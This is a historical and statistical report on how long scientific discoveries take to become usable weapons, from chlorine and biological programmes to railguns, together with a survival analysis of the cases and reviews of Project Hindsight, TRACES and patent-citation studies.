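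Historians disagree about why Germany held back from gas warfare in the Second World War. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, an article on History.com, finds little or no solid evidence for the popular explanation that Hitler was unwilling to use gas because he had been gassed in the First World War. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, said after the war that sensible army officers had thought gas warfare "utterly insane", because American air superiority would have exposed German cities to retaliation (quoted by the University of Bristol). Speer had reasons to present himself and his colleagues as sensible, but his explanation fits what other countries did. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The History of Chemical Warfare* attributes the absence of gas warfare in Europe partly to a balance of terror and to civil defence. Between 1921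 and 1943, Spain and France used gas against rebels in Morocco, Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, all against opponents who had little means of retaliating with gas.

The four decades between production and confirmed use therefore reflect decisions by leaders, and better chemistry would not have shortened them.

| Weapon | Discovery | Weapons work | Usable weapon | Interval | First use in war |
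|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1774 | From autumn 1914 | April 1915 | 141 years | April 1915 |
| Mustard gas | 1822–86 | During the war | July 1917 | 31–95 years | July 1917 |
| Nerve agents | December 1936 | From the late 1930s | 1942–45 | 5–8 years | 1963–67 (probable) or 1984 (confirmed) |

### From germ theory to state programmes

People tried to use disease as a weapon before they knew what caused it. In 1763 British officers at Fort Pitt, in North America, gave Native Americans blankets and a handkerchief from a smallpox hospital. Davison (2005), in *The Role of Scientific Discovery in the Establishment of the First Biological Weapons Programmes*, considers the intent to spread the disease unquestionable. But smallpox had already been spreading among Native Americans for two centuries, so nobody can tell whether the blankets caused the outbreak that followed.

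For biological weapons, a usable starting point is 1876, when the German physician Robert Koch showed that a particular bacterium causes anthrax. The idea that disease passes from person to person is thousands of years old and has no clear discovery date. Over the few decades after 1876, Koch, his pupils and their rivals identified the microbes behind many other diseases, including glanders (a disease of horses) in 1882, plague in 1894 and tularaemia in 1912.

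From 1915 to 1918 the German General Staff ran a secret campaign to infect horses, mules and other livestock that neutral countries were supplying to the Allies. Its agents used anthrax and glanders, 39 and 33 years after scientists had identified the microbes. Davison concludes that it "did not take long" for the new science to reach military operations. But the agents needed only small amounts of the microbes and simple techniques that physicians of the time knew, so there were few technical obstacles to an earlier attempt. There was no earlier attempt mainly because Germany had not fought a war in which it wanted to cut off its enemies' supply of horses.

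The results are unknown because more than 58,000 French army horses are thought to have caught glanders naturally during the war, and historians cannot separate any deliberate infections from these. In 1916 the German leadership also turned down two requests to use microbes against people, for moral and technical reasons.

In 1922 France began an organised programme to develop biological weapons for use against people. The Soviet Union followed in 1928 and Japan in 1932, and Britain, Canada and the United States started programmes around the time of the Second World War. Several of these governments acted largely out of fear of a German programme, but Germany's was small and disorganised, and Hitler prohibited all offensive work in 1942. A mistaken belief about Germany also created demand for the atomic bomb.

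The dates of these programmes overstate how long people worked on them. The French programme spanned eighteen years, of which perhaps ten involved serious work. France did little between 1927 and 1934 because it had accepted the Geneva Protocol, an international ban on using such weapons, and it suspended the programme after its defeat in 1940. In the Soviet Union, Stalin's purges removed dozens of leading microbiologists, including Yakov Fishman, who had founded the programme. Some prisoners continued their research in custody, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

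Japan had the largest programme of the period, with more than 10,000 staff. Its scientists killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. In the summer of 1939 Japanese forces fired biological shells at Soviet troops, but nobody knows whether the shells made anyone ill, and poor sanitation is a more likely cause of the disease there. From late 1939 to 1942 the programme's units spread disease in Chinese towns. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, calls the attacks in China the most extensive use of biological weapons on record and notes that almost all known victims of such weapons were Chinese, most of them civilians. Even so, Davison judges that Japan never developed an effective weapon system. Japanese troops also fell ill in the epidemics, and Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who led the programme, testified after the war that none of its bombs had been satisfactory.

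Sheldon Harris, a historian of the Japanese programme whom Davison cites, blamed this failure on poor organisation and on secrecy that kept specialists from sharing what they knew. Davison adds that the science of how disease travels through the air was still at an early stage. The American programme suggests that a lack of theory, testing and means of delivery was the bigger obstacle, though bad organisation may have made things worse in Japan. The American programme began in 1942 with ample money and British help, and it too failed to deliver during the war. In the spring of 1944 Winston Churchill asked for anthrax bombs so that Britain could retaliate if Germany attacked first, but the factory built to supply them was still preparing for production when the war ended. The United States built another plant in 1953 and was still running large field trials in 1964.

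By the late 1960s the US Army's stockpile of biological weapons included both anthrax and tularaemia. Scientists had identified the anthrax bacterium 36 years before the tularaemia bacterium, but this head start made little difference because both weapons depended on the same later work. Technical problems explain only part of the delay between discovery and weaponization. American interest in biological weapons rose during the Korean War and again under President Kennedy, while nuclear weapons made them seem less necessary.

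### Whether biological weapons were ever usable

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, just when, according to the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker, it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Tucker was reviewing Ed Regis's history of the programme, *The Biology of Doom*, in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000). He and Regis disagree about what the United States had given up.

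Regis calls biological weapons "exceedingly poor weapons" because he believes a weapon should make an enemy surrender by a visible display of force, and disease is invisible and slow. He thinks this explains why nobody has used such weapons on a large scale, and he rejects the usual explanations. He argues, for example, that uncertain weather did not stop armies from using gas in the First World War, and that a long-range attack would not necessarily rebound on the attacker.

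Tucker replies that an invisible threat may frighten people more than a visible one, and cites veterans of the 1991 Gulf War who found the possibility of an Iraqi biological attack among the most stressful parts of their service. He thinks biological weapons have rarely been used mainly because of moral revulsion. Nixon said publicly that he ended the programme because the weapons were unpredictable and might be impossible to control. Tucker argues that this reason was false, because years of trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably. Regis drew on more than 2,000 pages of government documents but gave no notes, so other historians cannot easily check his account of those trials.

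Regis accepts that biological weapons kill efficiently, but argues that armies have little demand for them because killing slowly and invisibly does not help an army win. Soviet officials seem to have reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Zilinskas suggests that the Soviet programme declined in the 1960s because most senior defence officials had come to think nuclear weapons were far superior.

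Government claims that nobody could test further complicate these histories. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, who headed the Soviet armed forces, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a chemical or bacteriological attack in kind. The Kremlin's civilian leaders thought he had been badly indiscreet. But historians of the programme are not sure that biological weapons had a place in Soviet military plans even when Germany invaded in June 1941.

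The interval from Koch's proof in 1876 therefore depends on what a weapon has to do.

| What counts as usable | End date | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of livestock | 1915 | 39 years |
| A government's claim to be ready | 1938 | 62 years |
| A stockpile backed by field trials | Late 1960s | About 90 years |
| Demonstrated value in battle | None by 2026 | At least 150 years (censored) |

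The third reading best fits the definition of a usable weapon, since a weapon can be usable without ever having been used. However, it relies on animal trials, which are not the same as use in war. The historical record supports the fourth reading. Carus finds that most programmes after 1945 were small and had only crude means of delivery, with the United States and the Soviet Union as the exceptions, and that the known attacks were hardly more advanced than Germany's in the First World War. But if applied consistently, the fourth reading would also class the hydrogen bomb as unusable because no country has used one in war, and few people would agree with that.

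The interval also depends on the starting date. Counted from 1942, when the United States began its programme, it is about 25 years on the third reading, which is closer to the time a determined government takes. The previous 66 years include the sabotage campaign and the Japanese programme, but for much of that time few people were trying to build such a weapon.

### Genetic engineering and the Soviet programme

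At about the time Nixon was giving up biological weapons, the Soviet Union decided to build a much larger programme around genetic engineering. The technique relies on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined from different sources. American researchers published the founding experiments in 1972 and 1973. Zilinskas dates the Soviet decision to between 1969 and 1971 in some passages and to about 1972 in others, and the first government decree to 1973. The Soviet Union therefore recognised a military use for the discovery and decided to fund it at the same time as the discovery was made, or even slightly before it.

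The main advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with many Western contacts who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, Ovchinnikov argued in a memorandum of 1970 or early 1971 that national defence required the new biology. Pasechnik had heard about the memorandum from friends and never read it. He also said that Ovchinnikov had copied the approach of a physicist who wrote to Stalin in 1938 about the need for nuclear weapons, which is doubtful because Hahn submitted his paper on fission only ten days before that year ended.

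Ovchinnikov's motive may have been mainly scientific. Soviet biology was far behind, and he reportedly said that the party's Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, but several former colleagues told Zilinskas and a co-author that he was not interested in weapons research for its own sake. If they were right, he created the demand for weapons research to get money for his field. He also needed an ally in the armed forces and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, a long-standing head of the biological weapons programme.

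The Soviet program received money quickly but had few trained people. Until 1964 the Soviet leadership had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose doctrines displaced genetics from teaching and research. Zilinskas writes that in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology, let alone know how to apply it. The theory was available in Western journals, so the obstacle was largely a lack of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had lost that knowledge by persecuting or sidelining the people who could have passed it on.

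The Soviet programme continued for about twenty years, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, until President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992. Outsiders know about it mainly from civilian scientists, who were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, and all the official documents were still secret in 2016. The end of the interval therefore cannot be dated reliably. If the Soviet armed forces had a usable weapon based on genetic engineering before the programme closed, the interval was at most about twenty years. If they did not, this is another censored case, and 1992 may not be the right year to stop counting, because Russia's military biological institutes have remained closed to outsiders.

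## Discoveries that did not become weapons, and the combined dataset

Nearly all the mechanisms dated so far became weapons. Leaving out those that did not makes every discovery look bound to become one. The list also favours short intervals between discovery and weapon. A mechanism discovered in 2000 can be on the list in 2026 only if it became a weapon within 26 years, and one that needs 60 years will be missing until 2060. Chlorine, which took 141 years, is on the list only because Scheele made the gas as early as 1774. Recent discoveries will therefore look quicker to weaponise than old ones even if the pace has never changed.

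A partial remedy is to add mechanisms that governments tried and failed to turn into weapons. The public record includes a few such cases, which stalled for different reasons.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and by 1901 physicists had published accounts of the burns that radium caused. Governments took a military interest only around 1940, after the discovery of fission. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Iraq, and a more doubtful one in Egypt. At least three states tested radiological weapons, but Potter and colleagues found no evidence that any country deployed them.

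In the United States, scientists promoted radiological weapons and persuaded enough military officials to get a testing programme, but they never won over Congress or the armed services as a whole. Nobody had found a compelling military task for the weapon and production had gone badly, so the money went to better-established chemical weapons and the fast-growing nuclear arsenal. American interest prompted the Soviet programme, which began in 1947 and faded after about ten years for similar reasons. American intelligence did not know it existed. Britain had been exploring radiological weapons since 1940 and effectively lost interest when it tested a nuclear bomb in October 1952.

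Better alternatives are the main explanation for these three countries, but not for Iraq. Iraq tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s and then gave up, even though it had no nuclear weapon to replace them. Potter and colleagues attribute this to technical and political reasons, but the details are thin because some former inspectors did not know about the programme or remembered it poorly. The evidence on Egypt is weaker still, resting largely on Israeli claims and on the testimony of Otto Joklik, a self-proclaimed arms merchant who was probably working for Israeli intelligence.

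No ban ended any of these programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty against radiological weapons in the 1970s but struggled to win international support for it, partly because nobody had precisely defined "radiological weapon". Potter and colleagues ask whether Russia's planned nuclear-powered torpedo, with an especially radioactive payload, is an oddity or the start of a revival of such weapons.

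### Weather modification

In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric, showed that seeding a cloud from an aircraft could make it release snow. Twenty years later the American armed forces tried to use cloud seeding to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. According to *Popeye the Weatherman*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, they carried out 56 trial seedings over southern Laos in October 1966 and concluded that they had a "valuable tactical weapon". The State Department agreed only provisionally, on condition that the operation stop if it became legally or politically controversial. The Pentagon saw these terms as an attempt to end the project, according to The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, relayed the approval in February 1967, and the seeding continued until 1972.

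It is doubtful that the seeding worked. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it had increased rainfall by up to 30 percent. According to Medic in the Green Time's *Operation Popeye* (2015), scientists dismissed the figure as a guess because nobody could separate the extra rain from an ordinary monsoon, and they said the enemy had no more trouble on the roads than was normal for the season. In *Perception-vs-Reality*, an article in an Air Force history journal, Reade (2024) warns that parts of the popular account of the operation are wrong and verge on myth.

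The operation meets only half of the definition of a usable weapon, because the armed forces used cloud seeding in quantity for about five years but could not show that it was reliable. The bottleneck was testing, since nobody could observe the same monsoon both with and without seeding.

A treaty now bans the hostile use of such techniques, but it did not end the operation. The treaty opened for signature on 18 May 1977 and entered into force on 5 October 1978, according to a later editor's note to Worldview's *Environmental War* (1975). By then the seeding had been over for years, and reporters and a Senate subcommittee had exposed it. Doubtful physics probably made the ban easier to accept, because the armed forces were giving up a method they could not prove useful.

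### The hafnium isomer

A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus that holds extra energy, which it usually releases as gamma rays. In the 1970s, physicists found an isomer of the metal hafnium with an unusually long half-life of 31 years. In 1999, a group led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays could make it release its extra energy at once. The claim attracted military funding because the isomer stores more energy per gram than chemical explosives, though less than the material in a fission bomb.

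The evidence was weak from the start (*Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications*, Physics Today, 2004). The Texas group had seen gamma rays increase by a few percent at two energies, and the increase was less than three standard deviations above the background. Within weeks other physicists pointed out that the nuclei would have to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory allowed. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, judged the experiment "inconclusive, at best".

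John Becker of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then led a test with an X-ray beam about 100,000 times as intense. In 2001 his group reported no effect. Collins objected that the sample's aluminium had blocked the X-rays that mattered. Becker's group repeated the test in 2002 without that flaw and again found nothing. Collins then said that the new sample contained too little of the isomer. He also reported a positive result from a more powerful X-ray source in Japan. A theorist in Moscow calculated that the mechanism Collins proposed was far too weak to produce the effect he reported.

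The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, nevertheless set up a panel at the end of 2002 to consider how to make the isomer in quantity. One of its members, William Herrmannsfeldt, begged the chairman to let Becker's side, as well as Collins, speak at the first meeting. The chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive". In 2004 DARPA cut the project's two-year budget of $30 million by about half. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2006) reproduces Livermore's own account, which reports no sign of triggered decay and no new concern for national security.

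Physics settled this case. The first good test took about two years, while the funding lasted at least five.

### The naval railgun

A railgun fires projectiles with electric current instead of gunpowder. The French inventor André Fauchon-Villeplée built a small working model in about 1917. The US Navy began developing one in 2005 and had spent $954.6 million by 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2021). The Navy spent another $141.9 million on a guided projectile. It first wanted the gun to support Marines ashore and later saw a use for it against missiles.

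The Navy paused work on the railgun at the end of 2021, citing tight budgets, the difficulty of integrating the gun with ships' combat systems, and the promise of other weapons, such as hypersonic missiles. The programme had also produced a competitor to the railgun, because engineers realised that guns already on the Navy's ships could fire the new projectile, though at lower speed, but the Navy stopped funding that option too.

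Railgun prototypes had fired successfully, so the remaining problems were in engineering rather than basic physics. TWZ's *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years* describes two that recur: the power and cooling equipment is bulky, and the barrels wear out and lose range and accuracy. The Navy might have solved these with more money, but it chose to spend the money on weapons it expected to be ready sooner.

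The pause may be temporary. The Navy fired its prototype again over three days in February 2025, although TWZ suggests that it may have been using the gun only as test equipment for other hypersonic research. Japan fired a railgun from a ship at a target vessel the same year. The US Navy's planned battleships are also supposed to carry a railgun. The Navy wants to buy the first ship in 2028 (Roza, 2026, *Trump-class battleship could cost almost as much as an aircraft carrier*). The Congressional Budget Office expects these ships to cost $18.3 billion each, while the Navy estimates $10.4 billion, so cost could stop the railgun a second time.

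### Mirror life, a halt before the discovery

Many of the molecules of life, including DNA and proteins, have a left- or right-handed form. Mirror life would be an organism built from their mirror images. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of scientists called for a moratorium because they feared the consequences if somebody did. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites estimates that such an organism is more than ten years away.

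Some of the scientists behind the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. They believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The argument since then has been about how much related research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules on their own may make useful drugs, and in September 2025 *Nature* published a commentary asking whether work on them should stop as well. In March 2026, according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing because laboratories had already built several of the parts. The National Academies' workshop report *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) still describes mirror life as nonexistent.

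Mirror life is therefore not a censored case, because nobody has yet shown the mechanism and the scientists hope that nobody will.

### The combined table

The table below combines these cases with the dated histories. "High" confidence means that historians can place both dates within a year or two and that there is little dispute about what those dates mark. A plus sign indicates a lower bound, which runs to the end of 2025 for the destructive laser and to the end of 2026 for the others.

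| Case | Discovery date | Usable weapon | Interval (years) | Main bottleneck | Confidence in dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetron radar | 1940 | 1942–43 | 2–3 | Materials | Medium |
| Nerve agents | Dec 1936 | 1942–45 | 5–8 | Industrial scale | Medium |
| Fission bomb | Dec 1938 | Aug 1945 | 6.6 | Demand, then industrial scale | High |
| Laser-guided bomb | 1960 | 1968–72 | 8–12 | No single obstacle stands out | Medium |
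| Thermonuclear bomb | 1934 | 1954 or later | 20 or more | Missing theory | Medium |
| Radar air defence | 1904 | Sept 1939 | 35 | Demand and materials, then testing | High |
| Mustard gas | 1822–86 | July 1917 | 31–95 | Demand | Low |
| Biological weapons | 1876 | Late 1960s | About 90 | Missing theory, testing and delivery | Low |
| Chlorine | 1774 | April 1915 | 141 | Industrial scale, then demand | High |
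| Destructive laser | 1960 | None | 65+ | Materials and delivery | Medium |
| Weather modification | 1946 | None (used 1967–72, effect unproved) | 80+ | Testing | Medium |
| Railgun | About 1917 | None | 109+ | Materials, then demand | Low |
| Radiological weapons | 1901 | None | 125+ | Demand | Medium |
| Weapons based on genetic engineering | 1972–73 | Unknown | Unknown | Tacit knowledge | Low |
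| Hafnium isomer | 1999 (claim only) | None | None | No effect found | High |

The last two rows cannot be used to calculate intervals. The Soviet genetic engineering programme could be either a success or a censored case, because its outcome is unknown. The hafnium claim never had a confirmed discovery date, and counting it as censored would imply that the weapon might still arrive. Excluding hafnium relies on hindsight, though. Anyone compiling this table in 1999 might well have included it, and a forecaster today cannot tell which new claims will fail in the same way.

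### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Four of the remaining 13 cases had not led to a weapon by 2026. Leaving them out would discard evidence that 65 years or more can pass without one. Treating 2026 as the year they became weapons would count four weapons that do not exist. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive, and most of them use a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958.

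The method estimates S(t), the share of discoveries that are still unweaponised t years after discovery:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over the event times up to t

An event time is an interval at which at least one discovery became a weapon. For each event time, d is the number of discoveries weaponised at that time, and n is the number not yet weaponised and still under observation just before it. Each factor is the share of those n discoveries that were not weaponised at that time. A censored case counts in n only up to its lower bound.

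The calculation uses one number for each case, taking the midpoint where the table has a range. The midpoints are 2.5 years for the magnetron, 6.5 for nerve agents, 10 for the laser-guided bomb and 63 for mustard gas. The thermonuclear bomb counts as 20 years and biological weapons as 90.

The magnetron is the first of the 13 cases to reach use, at 2.5 years, so S falls from 1 to 1 − 1/13, or 0.92. Nerve agents follow at 6.5 years, when 12 cases are left, and S becomes 0.92 × (1 − 1/12), or 0.85. Censoring first affects S after 63 years, when six cases are left. The laser is censored at 65 years and weather modification at 80. The two cases don't lower S themselves, but they reduce n to 4, so when biological weapons reach use at 90 years, S falls by a quarter instead of a sixth.

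| Years | Case weaponised | n, all 13 cases | S(t), all 13 cases | n, successes only | S(t), successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Magnetron radar | 13 | 0.92 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 6.5 | Nerve agents | 12 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 6.6 | Fission bomb | 11 | 0.77 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 10 | Laser-guided bomb | 10 | 0.69 | 6 | 0.56 |
| 20 | Thermonuclear bomb | 9 | 0.62 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 35 | Radar air defence | 8 | 0.54 | 4 | 0.33 |
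| 63 | Mustard gas | 7 | 0.46 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 90 | Biological weapons | 4 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 141 | Chlorine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The median interval, the time at which S first falls to one half or below, is 20 years for the successes alone and 63 years with the open cases included. Including the open cases also lowers the estimated share of discoveries that become weapons within 20 years from 56 percent to 38 percent.

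The estimate is not very reliable beyond about 63 years because few cases are left. In the bottom row, at 141 years, only chlorine remains under observation, so its use at Ypres reduces the estimate to zero. Taken literally, this would mean that every mechanism becomes a weapon within 141 years, but four of these 13 have not, and two of those four have gone more than a century without becoming weapons.

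### How far the numbers move

A single uncertain date can shift the median by decades. The median for all 13 cases is 35 years if the discovery of mustard gas is dated to 1886, and 90 years if it is dated to 1822. Counting the cloud seeding over Laos and Vietnam as a usable weapon from 1967 would also bring the median down to 35 years.

If the 13 cases were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share still unweaponised after 20 years, 62 percent in the table, would run from about 32 to 86 percent. The cases are neither a random sample nor independent. Radar and the laser each appear twice, and six of the nine successes reached use during one of the world wars or as the second began. Chlorine and mustard gas became weapons within about 27 months of each other because the same war created the demand, so the large difference between their intervals from discovery to use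 mostly reflects when chemists first made them. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that a case's chance of becoming a weapon depends on the years since discovery, but for these gases the timing of the war mattered more.

The largest source of error is probably the discoveries that never became weapons and are missing from the dataset. The railgun is on the list because the Navy publicly spent nearly a billion dollars on it, and hafnium is well known because prominent physicists quarrelled over it. Radiological weapons had no comparative history until Potter and two colleagues began writing one, some sixty years after the American and Soviet programmes ended. Smaller or more secret programmes may have left no published history at all. Adding seven more discoveries that had gone unweaponised for over 141 years would be enough to keep S above one half throughout, leaving the median undefined.

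The 38 percent figure is no guide to the chance that a newly published discovery will become a weapon within 20 years, because all the open cases here are mechanisms that a government spent money trying to use. Most discoveries in physics, chemistry and biology never attract a weapons programme, and a table that included them would show only a tiny share becoming weapons in any period.

Adding an open case can raise n at some event times but cannot raise d, so the correction can only increase the estimated share of unweaponised discoveries or leave it unchanged. The size of the correction is uncertain.

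## Statistical studies of the delay between science and its use

Studies of hundreds of military components or millions of patents have measured the delay between research and its use, and most of their averages fall between 7 and 25 years. The median for the 13 dated weapons cases was 63 years once the open cases were included. Most of the difference comes from what the studies counted and how far back they went.

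### Project Hindsight

The Department of Defense carried out Project Hindsight in the 1960s, partly because Congress had asked what the department's research spending was achieving. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) say in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* that the project involved more than 100 people over four years. Each team had about three months to study a weapon system. The team asked the engineers who had developed a component where they got the idea, then traced it back through each person or document named until they reached the originator.

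The teams described 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a full search would have found. About 91 percent were advances in technology, such as a new material or device, and 9 percent were advances in science. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering classed the science as either directed research, which starts from a problem somebody has stated and is reported back to that person, or undirected research, which starts from an observation and is reported to other scientists. The median delay between a scientific event and its use in the design of a weapon was nine years for directed basic research and 20 years or more for some undirected research.

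The second figure rests on only one or two events that were undirected in the strict sense. Nine percent of the 710 events, or about 64, were scientific, and in 98 percent of those the scientist was mainly responding to a known practical problem.

The nine years also end too early to compare with the weapons dated in this report, because they run only to a weapon's design. Development of the Bullpup missile began in 1954, and the first production run came in early 1958. The contract for the C-141 transport aircraft dates from April 1961, and the aircraft entered service in October 1964. If development added three or four years, directed research would typically have reached the armed forces after about 12 or 13 years.

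### Research that came after development began

About two thirds of the events came before the design of the system in which the teams found them. The share that came afterward was larger for the Lance and Minuteman II missiles.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributes this to how engineers judge proposals. They rely on experience and extrapolate where a new system goes beyond it. The more advanced the system, the more its designers have to extrapolate. When an extrapolation proves too optimistic, somebody has to do unplanned research.

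Lance and Minuteman II went straight from general research into full development. For two naval mines, the Mark 56 and Mark 57, the Navy first spent years working on prototypes at a low, steady level of effort, and the research events were spread fairly evenly over the whole period. Systems without such a prototype phase typically entered full development with about three times as many unsolved problems.

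A tight schedule could also lead designers to rely on existing technology. The first Polaris missile used surprisingly little new technology, probably because there was no time for work that would take long to complete. The later A-3 version used much more.

Some of the research behind a weapon is done after its programme starts, so faster research could shorten development as well as the period before it. But a complex weapon needs many advances at once, and a higher average speed of research helps only if the slowest of them also come faster. Minuteman II needed some 50 advances over Minuteman I, while a lighter howitzer with about 40 percent more range needed only five to seven.

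Individual pieces of research were cheap and started quickly. The median technological event paid for by the Department of Defense cost about $45,000, and taking it from a first demonstration to readiness for use cost on average another 15 times as much. The median wait between an idea and the start of work on it was a few days, and the average was three to four weeks. Physicists who asked for money for uranium research in 1939 and 1940 waited far longer. However, the sample would not include an idea that was abandoned after waiting ten years for money.

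### The dispute over the twenty-year window

Hindsight's teams generally looked for technology no older than 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. For Bullpup, a technological advance could therefore be at most nine years old when development began, and a scientific event at most 19. The results could not include a 30-year delay, however common such delays were.

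The dated histories illustrate the effect of such a limit. Nine of the weapons in the combined table reached use, with a median interval of 20 years. A 20-year window would exclude radar air defence, mustard gas, biological weapons and chlorine. The median for the remaining five, including the hydrogen bomb, which falls just inside the window, would be 6.6 years.

Hindsight's data suggest that its time window excluded much of the relevant science. Less than 16 percent of the technological events drew on science from after 1935. The others applied the unified theories of nineteenth-century physics, came from trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more, but said that the data could not settle its long-term value.

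The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research in American universities, answered Hindsight's preliminary results with its own study, TRACES. TRACES followed five civilian innovations back as far as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry). About 70 percent of the research events it found were "non-mission", meaning that the scientists had no particular application in mind.

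| Years before the innovation | Share of non-mission events already complete | Share of mission-oriented events already complete |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Interpolating between these figures gives a median delay of about 25 years for non-mission research and about 15 for mission-oriented research. Both are well above Hindsight's nine years.

The two studies differ in more than the periods they covered, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the period. TRACES counted events only until an innovation appeared, while Hindsight also counted those during development, when much of its late research took place. Leaving out late events makes the typical delay look longer. Each TRACES team classified its own events, under less detailed rules than Hindsight's, and may have classed too many as non-mission research. Both sponsors also had an interest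 in the result. The Department of Defense wanted to show that its own research programme was useful, and the National Science Foundation wanted to show the same for research without a military or commercial goal.

Defenders of Hindsight's short window argue that if older research had mattered most, the number of events would have risen towards the far edge of the window. In every system it fell instead, going back from about five years before development. This is good evidence that most of the improvements to existing kinds of weapon were recent. It is weaker evidence about older science, because non-mission research in TRACES was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, too early to fall within Hindsight's window. Hindsight's teams also traced a technology back only to the time of an earlier weapon if that weapon already used a cruder form of it.

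A second defence is that a longer window can mislead, because one reaching back fifty years from the 1960s includes the great advances in physics of the early twentieth century. Including them could make basic science look more important than it still was by the 1960s. This is a fair objection to using TRACES to argue for research budgets, but it does not apply to measuring the delay, since physics from the 1920s that reached a weapon in the 1960s did take 40 years to get there.

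### The repeat on Army systems

Between 2004 and 2006, Lyons and colleagues repeated Hindsight on a small scale for the US Army. Three researchers spent a year and a half studying the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They identified 134 "critical technology events", a broader category than Hindsight's because it included management decisions, such as the choice of a gas turbine for the tank.

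The researchers also compared each system only with its immediate predecessor, such as the Abrams with the M-60 tank. They explained that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to the quantum theory of the early twentieth century, but thought this would reveal little about what the Army had done to build a better tank. This suited their purpose of advising on research management, but it meant that the repeat study could not determine how long the older science had taken to be put to use.

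Lyons and colleagues disagreed with Hindsight's conclusion that science was most useful for explaining effects that engineers were already using. They found that basic research had directly supplied the foundations of the four systems, and that scientists had usually done it well before the programme began. Basic research was rarely needed during development, except when an unexpected obstacle came up.

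The later steps were less advanced when the programmes needed them. The researchers rated each technology on the Department of Defense's current readiness scale, which runs from 1 for new work to 9 for equipment proven in the field. When work on an event began, more of the technologies were at 4 or below than at 5 or above, meaning that most were still in the laboratory. The ratings are rough because the scale did not exist when most of the work took place. A study that looks for innovations will also naturally find immature technology. Still, the ratings fit Hindsight's finding that programmes often begin before all the necessary knowledge exists.

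### From papers to patents

Tracing inventions back to the science behind them through interviews is slow and depends on memory. Citations can be used to trace millions of inventions, because a patent lists earlier patents and often scientific papers. *The dual frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million papers and measured how far each patent was from science.

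The study measures distance as the smallest number of citations connecting a patent to a paper. A patent that cites a paper has a distance of one, a patent that cites no paper but cites another patent that does has a distance of two, and so on. About 61 percent of patents had a chain of citations leading back to a paper, and 80 percent of the papers that had ever been cited had one leading forward to a patent. Most of the linked patents and papers were two to four citations from the nearest paper or patent, respectively.

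The delay grows with the number of citation links between the patent and the paper. It averaged 6.66 years for patents that cite a paper directly and roughly 20 years for those six links away. The five extra links add about 13 years, or a little under three years each. On this evidence, much of a long delay comes after the first invention, as inventors build on one another's work. Faster science would not shorten this later period unless it also sped up invention.

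It is less clear whether the delays are changing. In clean energy, the average delay between papers and patents grew from about five years to about eight. Inventors may be taking longer to use new results, contrary to the common impression that science reaches use ever faster. The field may instead have matured, so that its patents still cite founding papers that get older every year. The start date of the database also matters, because the longest delay it can record grows with each year of patents. One field cannot show a general trend, and citations will be slow to reveal any effect of AI on the delay, because patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing.

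### Components, patents and new kinds of weapon

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, directed basic research | Scientific event | Design of a weapon | 9 (median) |
| Hindsight, some undirected research | Scientific event | Design of a weapon | 20 or more |
| TRACES, mission-oriented research | Research event | Civilian innovation | About 15 (median, interpolated) |
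| TRACES, non-mission research | Research event | Civilian innovation | About 25 (median, interpolated) |
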